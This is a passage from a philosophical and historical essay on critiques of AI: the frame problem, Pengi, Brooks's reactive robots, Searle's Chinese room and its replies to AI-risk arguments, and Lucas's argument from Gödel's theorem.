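Both results are about the general problem and its worst cases. People can't solve the worst cases either, so the proofs don't show that people act without plans. Drawing that conclusion would come close to what Papert called the superhuman human fallacy. But the results gave Chapman, who had been trying to build a better planner, a reason to try something else.

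### The frame problem

A robot that relies on an inner model also has to keep the model up to date. This raises the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant to a situation without checking everything one knows. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, uses a classroom to show how easily people manage this. Suppose a robot teacher's program stores the facts that the board is blank, the window is shut, the room is hot and some papers are lying on the desk. The robot then writes "open windows" on the board. Any person knows that the window is still shut, but the program can infer this only if it has a rule that writing on boards does not affect windows. It needs another rule for temperature, and so on. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 rules specifying which facts each action leaves unchanged.

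Programmers found a shortcut, which is to assume that every fact stays the same unless the description of an action lists it as changing. This works for writing on the board. But suppose the robot opens the window, and the description lists only one effect, that the window is open. Under the shortcut, the papers are still on the desk and the room is still hot, and on a cold, windy day both conclusions are wrong. The programmer can add that opening a window scatters papers in a wind unless something holds them down, but then the program has to consider wind, paperweights and anything else that could conceivably matter whenever it opens a window. Logicians have since found compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged, but these don't determine which side effects a program should consider.

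Marvin Minsky suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter in them. He called these descriptions frames, a name unrelated to the frame problem. Dreyfus objected that the program would need a further frame to recognize which situation it was in, and another to recognize when to use that one. This objection repeats his regress argument about rules and has the same weakness, but in the 1980s no machine could recognize everyday situations by other means.

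### How philosophy reached the laboratory

Chapman worked closely with Philip Agre, another graduate student in the laboratory. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that he came to MIT knowing little besides mathematics and computing, and that every thesis topic he tried led him back to a solution somebody had already published. He became interested in planning and began to fill notebooks with detailed accounts of his daily life, including one about silverware that kept moving toward the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. After a couple of years he was convinced that AI should start from people's routine dealings with a familiar world rather than from problem-solving inside the head.

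He had trouble explaining this to anyone but Chapman and a few other friends, so he looked for people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. Two of them were Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Suchman had studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system was designed to infer their plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that plans are ways of talking about action before and after it happens, and do not determine its course. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but in the water "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill.

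Dreyfus and Suchman introduced Agre to Heidegger's *Being and Time* and to the work of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied the methods ordinary people use to make sense of social life. Agre found both impenetrable at first, and later realized that he had been reading them as if they were specifications for a machine.

Dreyfus, however, traces Agre and Chapman's approach to a talk he gave in March 1986, "Why AI Researchers should study *Being and Time*", and the discussion after it. Several graduate students had invited him to speak at the laboratory that had once shunned him. But Chapman writes in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that several researchers, including himself, independently realized in 1985 that activity does not require plans. Agre also says his own intuitions came before his reading, so Dreyfus probably overstates the talk's influence.

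There is still good evidence of influence. Dreyfus quotes a later book in which Agre says he based his main technical idea on "a rough analogy with Heidegger's analysis of everyday intentionality". Agre did the work himself, and he names both the critics who helped him and the philosopher they led him to, which is enough to say that the critique changed research. It gave two dissatisfied AI researchers a theory for something they already half believed.

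### Pengi

The program that came out of this plays a video game called Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. The bees can kick blocks too. If the player has five options at each step (four directions and a kick), looking ahead ten steps means considering 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, sequences. The bees move partly at random, and will have spoiled most of those sequences by the second or third step.

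The program in Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) represents things by the part they play in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I'm pushing". Agre called these deictic representations, from the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", which pick out different things depending on who uses them and where. A conventional program would instead give every bee and block a name, store all their positions and keep the list current.

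When a bee approaches, Pengi's visual system places a marker, a kind of internal pointer, on the bee and keeps it there as the bee moves. The program checks the relative positions of the marked objects, for instance whether a block lies in line between the penguin and the bee. Rules then propose actions, such as running away from a pursuer or kicking a block that would hit it. If the proposals conflict, further rules choose between them. The program acts and immediately repeats the process with the changed screen. When a different bee comes closer, it becomes "the bee that is chasing me", and the same rules apply without the program having to identify individual bees. To a spectator, this looks like a planned escape, though the program contains no plan.

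Chapman later adapted the machinery to a puzzle that seems to require planning, stacking lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". To check whether a block is free to move, the program puts one marker on it and moves another up the stack to the top block. If both markers end on the same block, nothing is on top of it. If not, the program removes the top block and checks again.

Agre was frank about Pengi's limits. The program saw the whole board from above, as a player does, and had no body to give it a particular location. Any part of the screen could therefore matter at any moment, and the program constantly had trouble attending to the right things. It could keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen. Agre did not think Pengi was the clear alternative to planning that he and Chapman had hoped for.

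Other researchers cited the 1987 paper widely, but this isn't good evidence that its philosophy persuaded them. Agre points out that the American military was becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots at the time, and that its research agency and AI researchers soon agreed on the need for "reactive planning", with little participation from him or Chapman.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist in the same laboratory, reached a similar position by working with real machines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that a robot needs no inner model because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it properly and often enough.

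He built control systems in layers, each of which connects sensors to movement by itself. The lowest layer of his robot Allen avoided obstacles by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength of 1/d² for an obstacle at distance d. For example, an obstacle one meter ahead gives a backward push of 1, and a wall two meters to the right gives a leftward push of 1/4. The combined force points backward and about 14 degrees to the left, and the robot moves that way if the force is strong enough. A reflex also stopped the robot if something appeared right in front of it. The next layer chose a new random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the forces from the obstacles, so that Allen wandered without hitting things. The top layer picked out distant places and steered toward them, measuring how far the robot had moved and correcting the heading when the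 lower layers had forced a detour.

When two layers send different commands, the higher one can block a message on its way to the motors or replace it with its own. It has to keep sending to stay in control, because the block lapses after a fraction of a second. Brooks's toy cars Tom and Jerry ran three layers on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove toward whatever moved, and another stopped the car before it hit anything. Together they made the car follow moving objects at a distance, though no component was designed to do that.

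Brooks appealed to evolution to justify starting with such simple creatures. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, he inferred that they are the hard part and that reason is fairly simple once they are in place. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Stanford CART, made a similar argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that making a computer play checkers or do well on an intelligence test is comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

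The observation is better than the argument from evolution. Evolution was not directed at producing reason, so the time it took is little evidence of how hard reason is to engineer. Brooks mentions another interpretation of the same dates, that symbols were the key invention and everything sped up once they existed. He rejects it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. Moravec did not treat the paradox as a reason to doubt machine intelligence. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

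Brooks's own statements suggest that he was not another convert to Heidegger. Dreyfus notes that Brooks began publishing on the approach in the year of Dreyfus's MIT talk, but Brooks's laboratory memo on the layered design is dated September 1985, six months before the talk. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks acknowledged a resemblance to work inspired by Heidegger but said that his own rested on engineering considerations. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalls that his work on robot fingers involved so much symbolic algebra that he decided animals could not be doing anything of the kind. He then spent a month in southern Thailand with his wife's family, whose language he didn't speak, and told MIT Technology Review that he passed the time watching insects get about with tiny brains.

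He did later credit Dreyfus with being right that the way people operate in the world depends on having a body, and in 1991 he listed Agre and Chapman's work among the insights behind the movement. In neither remark did he say that his robots came from philosophy. Without his testimony, the resemblance would have looked like strong evidence of influence.

### Vera and Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, Dreyfus's old opponent, and the psychologist Alonso Vera answered the new movement in *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots are symbolic systems like any others. They define a symbol as a pattern that denotes something and that a system can compare with other patterns. "The bee that is chasing me" can denote different bees at different times and still be a symbol, because "this" and "she" are symbols and what they denote also changes.

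They support the point with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can solve it by following a set of rules, without storing a plan. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if possible. Otherwise, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. With two disks on peg A and peg C as the target, the small disk is in the way of the large one, so it goes to B. The large disk then goes to C, and the small one follows. The rules still work if somebody rearranges the disks halfway through. This is a clear case of situated action, and it consists of the kind of explicit rules that Simon had been writing for decades.

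Vera and Simon also object to Suchman's example of the canoeist. They argue that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to enter the rapids, and that stunt performers say nearly all of their work is planning. For them, a sensible plan is a strategy that includes ways to recover from going off course, rather than a fixed sequence of movements. This is a good answer to the claim that plans have no effect on action, but a weaker defense of the planning programs of the time, many of which produced fixed sequences.

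Vera and Simon are right that Pengi uses symbols, since it has explicit rules and internal items that stand for things. Their claim that Brooks's robots also use symbols depends on a very broad definition. They are willing to count an active neuron as a symbol, and they believe, without giving an argument, that a neural network trained to drive is symbolic too. On that definition, almost any device that responds selectively to its surroundings uses symbols. Dreyfus had attacked the much narrower idea that intelligence comes from applying written rules to a store of facts, and showing that Brooks's robot Allen contains symbols in the broad sense does not support that idea.

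Vera and Simon make a stronger case when they question how far the approach can go. A chimpanzee carried by a roundabout route to a place where food is hidden will later go back there directly, which requires some lasting representation of the area. A robot that relies only on its sensors can't do this, because the food is out of sight. Brooks had aimed for insect-level intelligence by 1990, and Vera and Simon had found no report that he had reached it.

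### Dreyfus on the failure of Heideggerian AI

By 2007 Dreyfus thought the robots had failed. He praised Agre for understanding one part of Heidegger better than he had himself. When people are absorbed in using things, they respond to possibilities for action rather than to objects with properties, and Pengi's representations partly captured this. But Pengi's programmer had decided in advance what could ever be relevant, and the program learned nothing from playing. Brooks's robots likewise responded to only a few fixed features of their surroundings. Both projects, in Dreyfus's words, "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". A robot that stores no facts doesn't have to work out which ones are out of date, but it also can't detect when something becomes important for the first time.

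Dreyfus was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks began in the 1990s with the philosopher Daniel Dennett among his collaborators. They hoped it would eventually speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that progress had been slower than expected because there were too few graduate students. Dreyfus replied with his old objection to treating intelligence as a continuum, and repeated his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Brooks was more willing than Dennett to admit that something might be missing, and wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it".

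Dreyfus saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits smell. In Freeman's account, a rabbit's brain settles into one of several patterns of activity, each reflecting what a class of smells has meant to the animal, rather than storing a separate record for each odor. Learning a new smell slightly shifts all the other patterns. Experience thus changes what strikes the rabbit as significant, and the rabbit doesn't have to search a list of facts for the relevant ones. Dreyfus added in a note that, to explain how the animal then acts, the model would need reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior according to reward.

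Dreyfus and Simon, who agreed on little else, both identified learning as what was missing. Vera and Simon report that learning was also the real challenge in building a program to play *Super Mario Bros.* Agre, Chapman and Brooks had shown that simple mechanisms can produce sensible behavior, but they had to design the mechanisms for each task by hand. Robots now learn from data much of what Brooks's team designed.

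Dreyfus drew the stronger conclusion that a machine would find the right things significant only if it had a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures and cultural background. He attributed the idea of supercomputers with such models to Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, and said these supercomputers "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world." Joy, a computer scientist, had warned in 2000 that intelligent robots might displace humanity, but Dreyfus did not discuss the warning further. The failure of two hand-built approaches is weak support for such a general claim, and his own account of what they lacked suggests trying a system that learns before trying to simulate a whole human being.

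### What lasted

The critique had its clearest success in human-computer interaction. Terry Winograd, by then a critic of the symbolic AI he had helped to build, wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Fernando Flores. They took from Heidegger the idea that a tool in skilled use disappears from attention, as a steering wheel does for a driver, and becomes noticeable only when something goes wrong. Their example was a person who tries to send an electronic message and reads "Mailbox server is reloading". The sender now has to think about equipment that only engineers should need to know about. Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should anticipate such breakdowns and study what people actually do with computers. Vera and Simon heartily endorsed studying users, but denied that it counted against symbolic theories of the mind. Suchman's book also became standard reading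 in the field. Designers had other reasons to watch their users, so the two books don't fully explain why they did.

In robotics, fast reactions without a central model became an ordinary technique. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners covered a floor by spiraling, following walls and turning away from obstacles. Later Roombas build maps, which lets them clean more efficiently. Robotics followed a broadly similar course, keeping the fast reactions but largely dropping the idea that a robot needs no model of the world.

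Adding symbolic reasoning to a reactive system has worked better than Brooks's approach of doing without it. In 1991 he dismissed such attempts, saying that they only pushed the limits of reasoning a little further off. Navlab, a robot van from Carnegie Mellon University, was already combining the two in roughly this way. In one version, a neural network that had learned from a human driver kept the van on the road, but it could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a component with a map took over at such points. Self-driving cars still combine quick reactions with maps and route planning.

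Moravec's paradox is still used as a rule of thumb. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, no robot could have cleared the table in an unfamiliar house. Moravec's claim was about which abilities machines would acquire late, and it gives no reason to think they will never acquire them.

Agre had wanted to replace AI's foundations, but by 1997 he judged that research in his style had become one accepted approach among several. He left AI for social science, and Chapman went on to write a broader criticism of rationalist thought.

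### Agre on why AI researchers could not hear their critics

Agre thought his colleagues' training had made certain criticisms nearly unintelligible to them, as his own training once had to him. They valued turning vague ideas into precise mechanisms above everything else, so a text that described no mechanism seemed empty to them. He did not think they were stupid or dishonest.

AI researchers used the word "planning" in both a narrow and a broad sense. In a program, a plan is a specific data structure, a list of steps much like a program itself. When they talked about people, they called any orderly behavior planning. A critic who denied that people follow plans meant the narrow sense, but researchers heard a denial that people's behavior has any order at all. Someone who built a program without plans had a different problem, because colleagues could still describe it as having plans and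 conclude that it was nothing new. Vera and Simon's reply, which thanks Agre for comments on a draft, makes much the same argument. By Agre's own account, he and Winograd had a similar exchange in print, in which each told the other that his technical ideas were less new than he claimed.

Agre's colleagues also held that the only legitimate criticism of a system was a better system. They told him that if his philosophy was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He considered this unfair because it required critics to state their disagreement in the terms they rejected, and it excluded valuable objections that came without a program.

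Agre is right that an objection can be sound before anyone has built the alternative, as Dreyfus's objection to writing down common sense was. But the demand for a program also helped him. He discovered what was wrong with Pengi by building it, and reading Heidegger would not have taught him that a program with a view from above has trouble directing its attention. The laboratory was also less closed than his diagnosis suggests. It let students invite Dreyfus, and it paid Agre a graduate salary for years while he read phenomenology.

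Agre admitted that he had caused a good deal of ill will by forcing Heidegger's ideas on people who did not want to hear them, and he came to think that lecturing researchers in the language of another discipline was destructive. He advised critics instead to work out what problems a mistaken assumption should cause in a program, and then to look for them there.

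## John Searle's Chinese room

Dreyfus, Agre and Brooks disagreed with their colleagues about what programs could do. John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy alongside Dreyfus at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a program could use language exactly as a person does, but he denied that it would understand anything as a result. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind.

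Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger that arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this is never stated. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

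### The argument

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he identifies them all only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he passes back answers. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, and nobody outside can tell that he understands only the English ones. He argues that a computer programmed with the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

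The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

Searle also concluded, more generally, that syntax alone can never produce semantics. A program works on the syntax of symbols, meaning their shapes and the rules for combining them, whereas a mind also has semantics, because its thoughts are about things. Searle regarded brains as machines and thought that a manufactured copy of a nervous system might well think, but he denied that running a program could be enough for thought.

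### The systems reply and the robot reply

The systems reply holds that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that this system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would contain the whole system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

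That last step is a mistake. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which few cricketers could solve themselves. Something inside a person can therefore do what the person cannot. The philosopher David Cole imagines the people outside asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle. If there is any understanding behind them, it belongs to someone or something else, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it.

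Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system understands. His complaint is fair, because they showed only that the system might understand.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the picture of a man with a rulebook, which is misleading about scale. A language model with 200 billion weights needs roughly 400 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man who did one every second, without sleeping, would take nearly 13,000 years to produce that token. There is little reason to trust anyone's intuitions about whether anything in that process would understand Chinese.

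Proponents of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room would not know what its words mean. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle noted that this already gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols are still meaningless to him.

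The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a word and the world, not that every link would fail. Researchers in developmental robotics have since built robots that hear an object's name while looking at it from several angles. Their work resembles the robot reply, but that doesn't show that Searle influenced them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus revived the question of whether words need such a link, this time for language models.

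### Acting intelligently and really thinking

The journal that published Searle's paper printed 27 comments with it, and Minsky was among the early critics. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. But people who built AI systems did not need to refute him, because he had not identified anything their programs would be unable to do.

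The field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, distinguishes the weak AI hypothesis, that machines could act as if they were intelligent, from the strong AI hypothesis, that machines that did so would really be thinking. According to the 2003 edition, quoted in Technology Decisions' *The strong and the weak*, AI researchers take weak AI for granted and "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis". Ljunglöf (2013), in *Philosophy of AI*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, adds the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim.

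Searle used the term "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. The textbook uses it somewhat differently, for a claim about what machines can do. Dreyfus disputed that claim, while Searle granted it for the sake of argument, so engineers had a professional reason to worry about Dreyfus's objections but not Searle's. Researchers who said that their programs explained human understanding could not ignore Searle in the same way, because they were making a claim about people.

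AI risk writers built their case on the same distinction between what a machine can do and whether it is conscious. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field that matters, according to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to his book. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, points out that he also calls this definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Russell, by then a risk writer as well as a textbook author, wrote that his main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions."

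Chalmers most carefully separates objections about behavior from objections about mind in his 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion. One of his arguments for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. He uses "emulation" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its behavior. Dreyfus and Penrose deny that a computer could do this, while Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny that an emulation would necessarily have a mind.

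Chalmers answers Dreyfus and Penrose differently from Searle and Block. He replies to Penrose that engineers could exploit the same physical processes as the brain. An AI in his sense need not be a computer. This reply also works against Dreyfus, who allows that those processes may resemble a neural network's. To Searle and Block, Chalmers replies that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, is a matter of behavior, by which he means a system's physical outputs. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, and that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind, but his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this.

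### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle maintained that his objection was relevant to AI risk. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the computation really happens in that person's mind. In his view, a pocket calculator goes through electrical states that exist whatever anyone thinks, but they count as addition only because people interpret them that way. Searle concluded that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that there was therefore no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up by themselves to kill people.

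He also anticipated the objection that only behavior matters. He agreed that no one needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But he wrote that people who fear a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle had this backwards. He pointed out that computers that drive cars already endanger people and that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe. Floridi, writing to the magazine about his own book, agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know. He called them no cleverer than a toaster, but said the pressing problem was what they were becoming able to do despite this. MIRI complained that Searle had answered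 a Hollywood story in which machines acquire pride or resentment and rebel, and that he never mentioned the passages where Bostrom sets consciousness aside.

Risk writers have continued to treat the matter as closed. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forumite (2022) asked whether Searle's review meant that many people there were wasting their time. Another user replied that Searle's arguments were "just not that relevant to work on AI alignment", and quoted Chalmers. That user then found the review and saw that Searle had considered this response, but still thought his argument about motivation was unconvincing.

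### Does a machine need motives to be dangerous?

Searle's own thought experiment suggests that a computer could do what Bostrom fears without having real motives. If a man who understands no Chinese can produce perfect Chinese answers, a machine without motives can presumably produce the actions of someone who has them. So if Searle is right that real motives require consciousness and that no program produces it, no computer will ever hate anyone, but computers could still cause the same harm. In 1980 Searle even allowed that people would find it "irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human and they didn't know how it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot smashing up much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, following his rulebook and unaware of the damage. The robot would do this damage even though Searle was not guilty of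 anything.

Searle's point about calculators doesn't help him either. Perhaps a machine computes only relative to an observer, but he says its electrical states are real regardless. If one of those states opens a valve, the valve is open no matter how anyone interprets the circuit.

Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill, so he must mean that machines will not cause a catastrophe unless somebody intends it. But machines already do harm that nobody intended. MIRI recounts that in 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarizes Searle's view that computers, like fire or nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them. Fire is an awkward example for Searle, because it has no desires and can still spread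 from a carefully tended hearth and burn down a town.

Russell explains how a system could cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified. If its objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides ten units of river water between a factory and a town downstream. If its objective is only to maximize the factory's output, which rises with the water the factory gets, the best solution is to give the factory all ten units, so the program could leave the town with none without any hostility toward it.

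Searle could still be right about the danger if some ability that a catastrophe requires, such as long-range planning, turned out to depend on consciousness. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But that would be a discovery about what unconscious machines can do, and the Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect it. Being unconscious would not make AI systems safe, though Thorstad is right that the claim that they will seek power over people needs a separate argument.

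### Forecasts from a thought experiment

Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2014 review of AI predictions also covered Dreyfus, found Searle a difficult case because he set no limit on what a machine could do. They thought the Chinese room would not convince anyone who didn't share his intuitions. But they also thought those intuitions, and some of his remarks about the AI of his day, implied three forecasts.

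One forecast drawn from the Chinese room was that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics might help people design better AI. Another was that symbolic AI would fail because its supporters credited simple programs with understanding. Winograd's program SHRDLU, for instance, used labels such as "red", "block" and "pick up" but could not apply these concepts outside its small world. Armstrong and colleagues judged both forecasts correct and cited the move away from symbolic AI as proof. That move supports the forecast about symbolic AI, though Dreyfus had made it earlier and more directly. It supports the forecast about philosophy only if philosophical progress helped cause it, and Armstrong and colleagues give no evidence that it did.

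The remaining forecast was that, other things being equal, a team building AI from brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than a team programming a computer. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge. The forecast now looks wrong, since today's most capable systems are programs that run on digital chips. But that hardly counts against Searle, because Armstrong and colleagues had to assume, to derive the forecast, that simulating understanding is harder for a system that lacks it. Searle never said so, and his thought experiment works only if a system without understanding can simulate it perfectly.

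### Could an AI system be conscious?

Learning that an AI system was conscious might not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous it was, but, as MIRI notes, people would then have to consider its well-being. Searle's question therefore still has to be considered when deciding how to treat AI systems.

Searle's own answer was that brains cause consciousness through their biology. In the 2014 review, he argued by analogy that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, while an artificial heart does, even though it contains no muscle. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, and he said nobody yet knew how much of its biochemistry this would take. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) dismissed the argument about calculators as a quibble but considered this the right question. The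 heart analogy does not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because a simulated calculator does give correct sums, and the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like pumping blood or doing arithmetic.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the biological view in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). "Biological naturalism" is Searle's name for his own position. Seth argues that people expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. He doubts that consciousness is a kind of computation, since a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. A neuron's activity is closely tied to its chemistry and to keeping itself alive. The brain also constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, which Seth thinks gives rise to emotion and the basic feeling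 of being alive. He concludes that consciousness probably depends on life and that current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious, though he does not claim to have proved this.

Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, which gives Seth's view some support. But these creatures also share many other features, including a common ancestry, and we cannot tell from these examples alone which features matter. Some philosophers try to isolate the role of biology by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with devices that affect neighboring neurons in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking normally. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, the person would at some stage stop meaning anything by the words, and nobody else could tell. That is hard to believe, but someone who shares Seth's view can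 reply that no device could do everything a neuron does without being alive.

Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a language model can stop after any token, wait a second or a year, and continue as if nothing had happened, whereas a mouse running from a cat cannot pause. Shanahan resists concluding from this that a model's experience, if it had any, would be a series of disconnected instants, because the model takes account of the conversation so far each time it produces a token.

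Shanahan, who draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, does not think there is a hidden fact about whether a language model is conscious. People learned to use the word "conscious" among other creatures with bodies, in a world they shared, which is a reason not to apply it to one. But people in every culture have also talked about ghosts, angels and gods as conscious beings. Shanahan hopes that living with these systems and studying how they work will eventually produce an informed consensus on how to talk about them and treat them. Searle would not have accepted this answer, because he held that the difference between a mind and a thermostat lies in the things themselves and not "in the eye of the beholder".

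## Gödel's theorem and the arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Searle allowed that a program might answer every question as well as a person does, but the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that for any machine there is at least one mathematical truth that a person can see and the machine cannot produce. He based his argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

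A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, for instance, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that if a consistent formal system F contains basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in F.

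Gödel found such a statement by giving every formula and every proof a number, which turns "this formula has a proof in F" into a claim about whole numbers. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in F". Suppose F contained a proof of G. Checking a proof is a calculation, and F can express calculations, so F would also contain a proof that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. That is what G means, so G is true.

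Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F itself can prove this conditional. By his second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. Otherwise, it could combine the two results to prove G.

### Lucas's argument and Turing's earlier answer

Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, which someone could write down as axioms and rules. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true would then be the theorems of a formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true.

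An engineer could add the missing sentence as an axiom, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that kept adding Gödel sentences by rule would still have a Gödel sentence of its own, because the rule would be part of its specification. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

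Turing had answered this kind of argument eleven years earlier. His main objection was that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He also remarked that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that catching out one machine is only a "petty triumph", since another machine may know the answer. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines at once or show that minds are superior, because if a mind can see one truth that a given machine cannot produce, the mind is not that machine. This answers the remark about petty triumphs but not Turing's main objection, because Lucas still has to show that the mind can see the truth in question.

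To do that, he has to know the machine's formal system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the paper appeared, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* treats it as the standard response. People have good reasons to think Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a system that captured everything a person can do in mathematics might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Even experts have misjudged far simpler systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a system of Church's own, which two other logicians later proved inconsistent.

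Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. He thought an inconsistent machine would assert anything, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. He also thought people must assume their own consistency to think. But a necessary assumption can still be false, and a machine could also assume its own consistency without being able to prove it.

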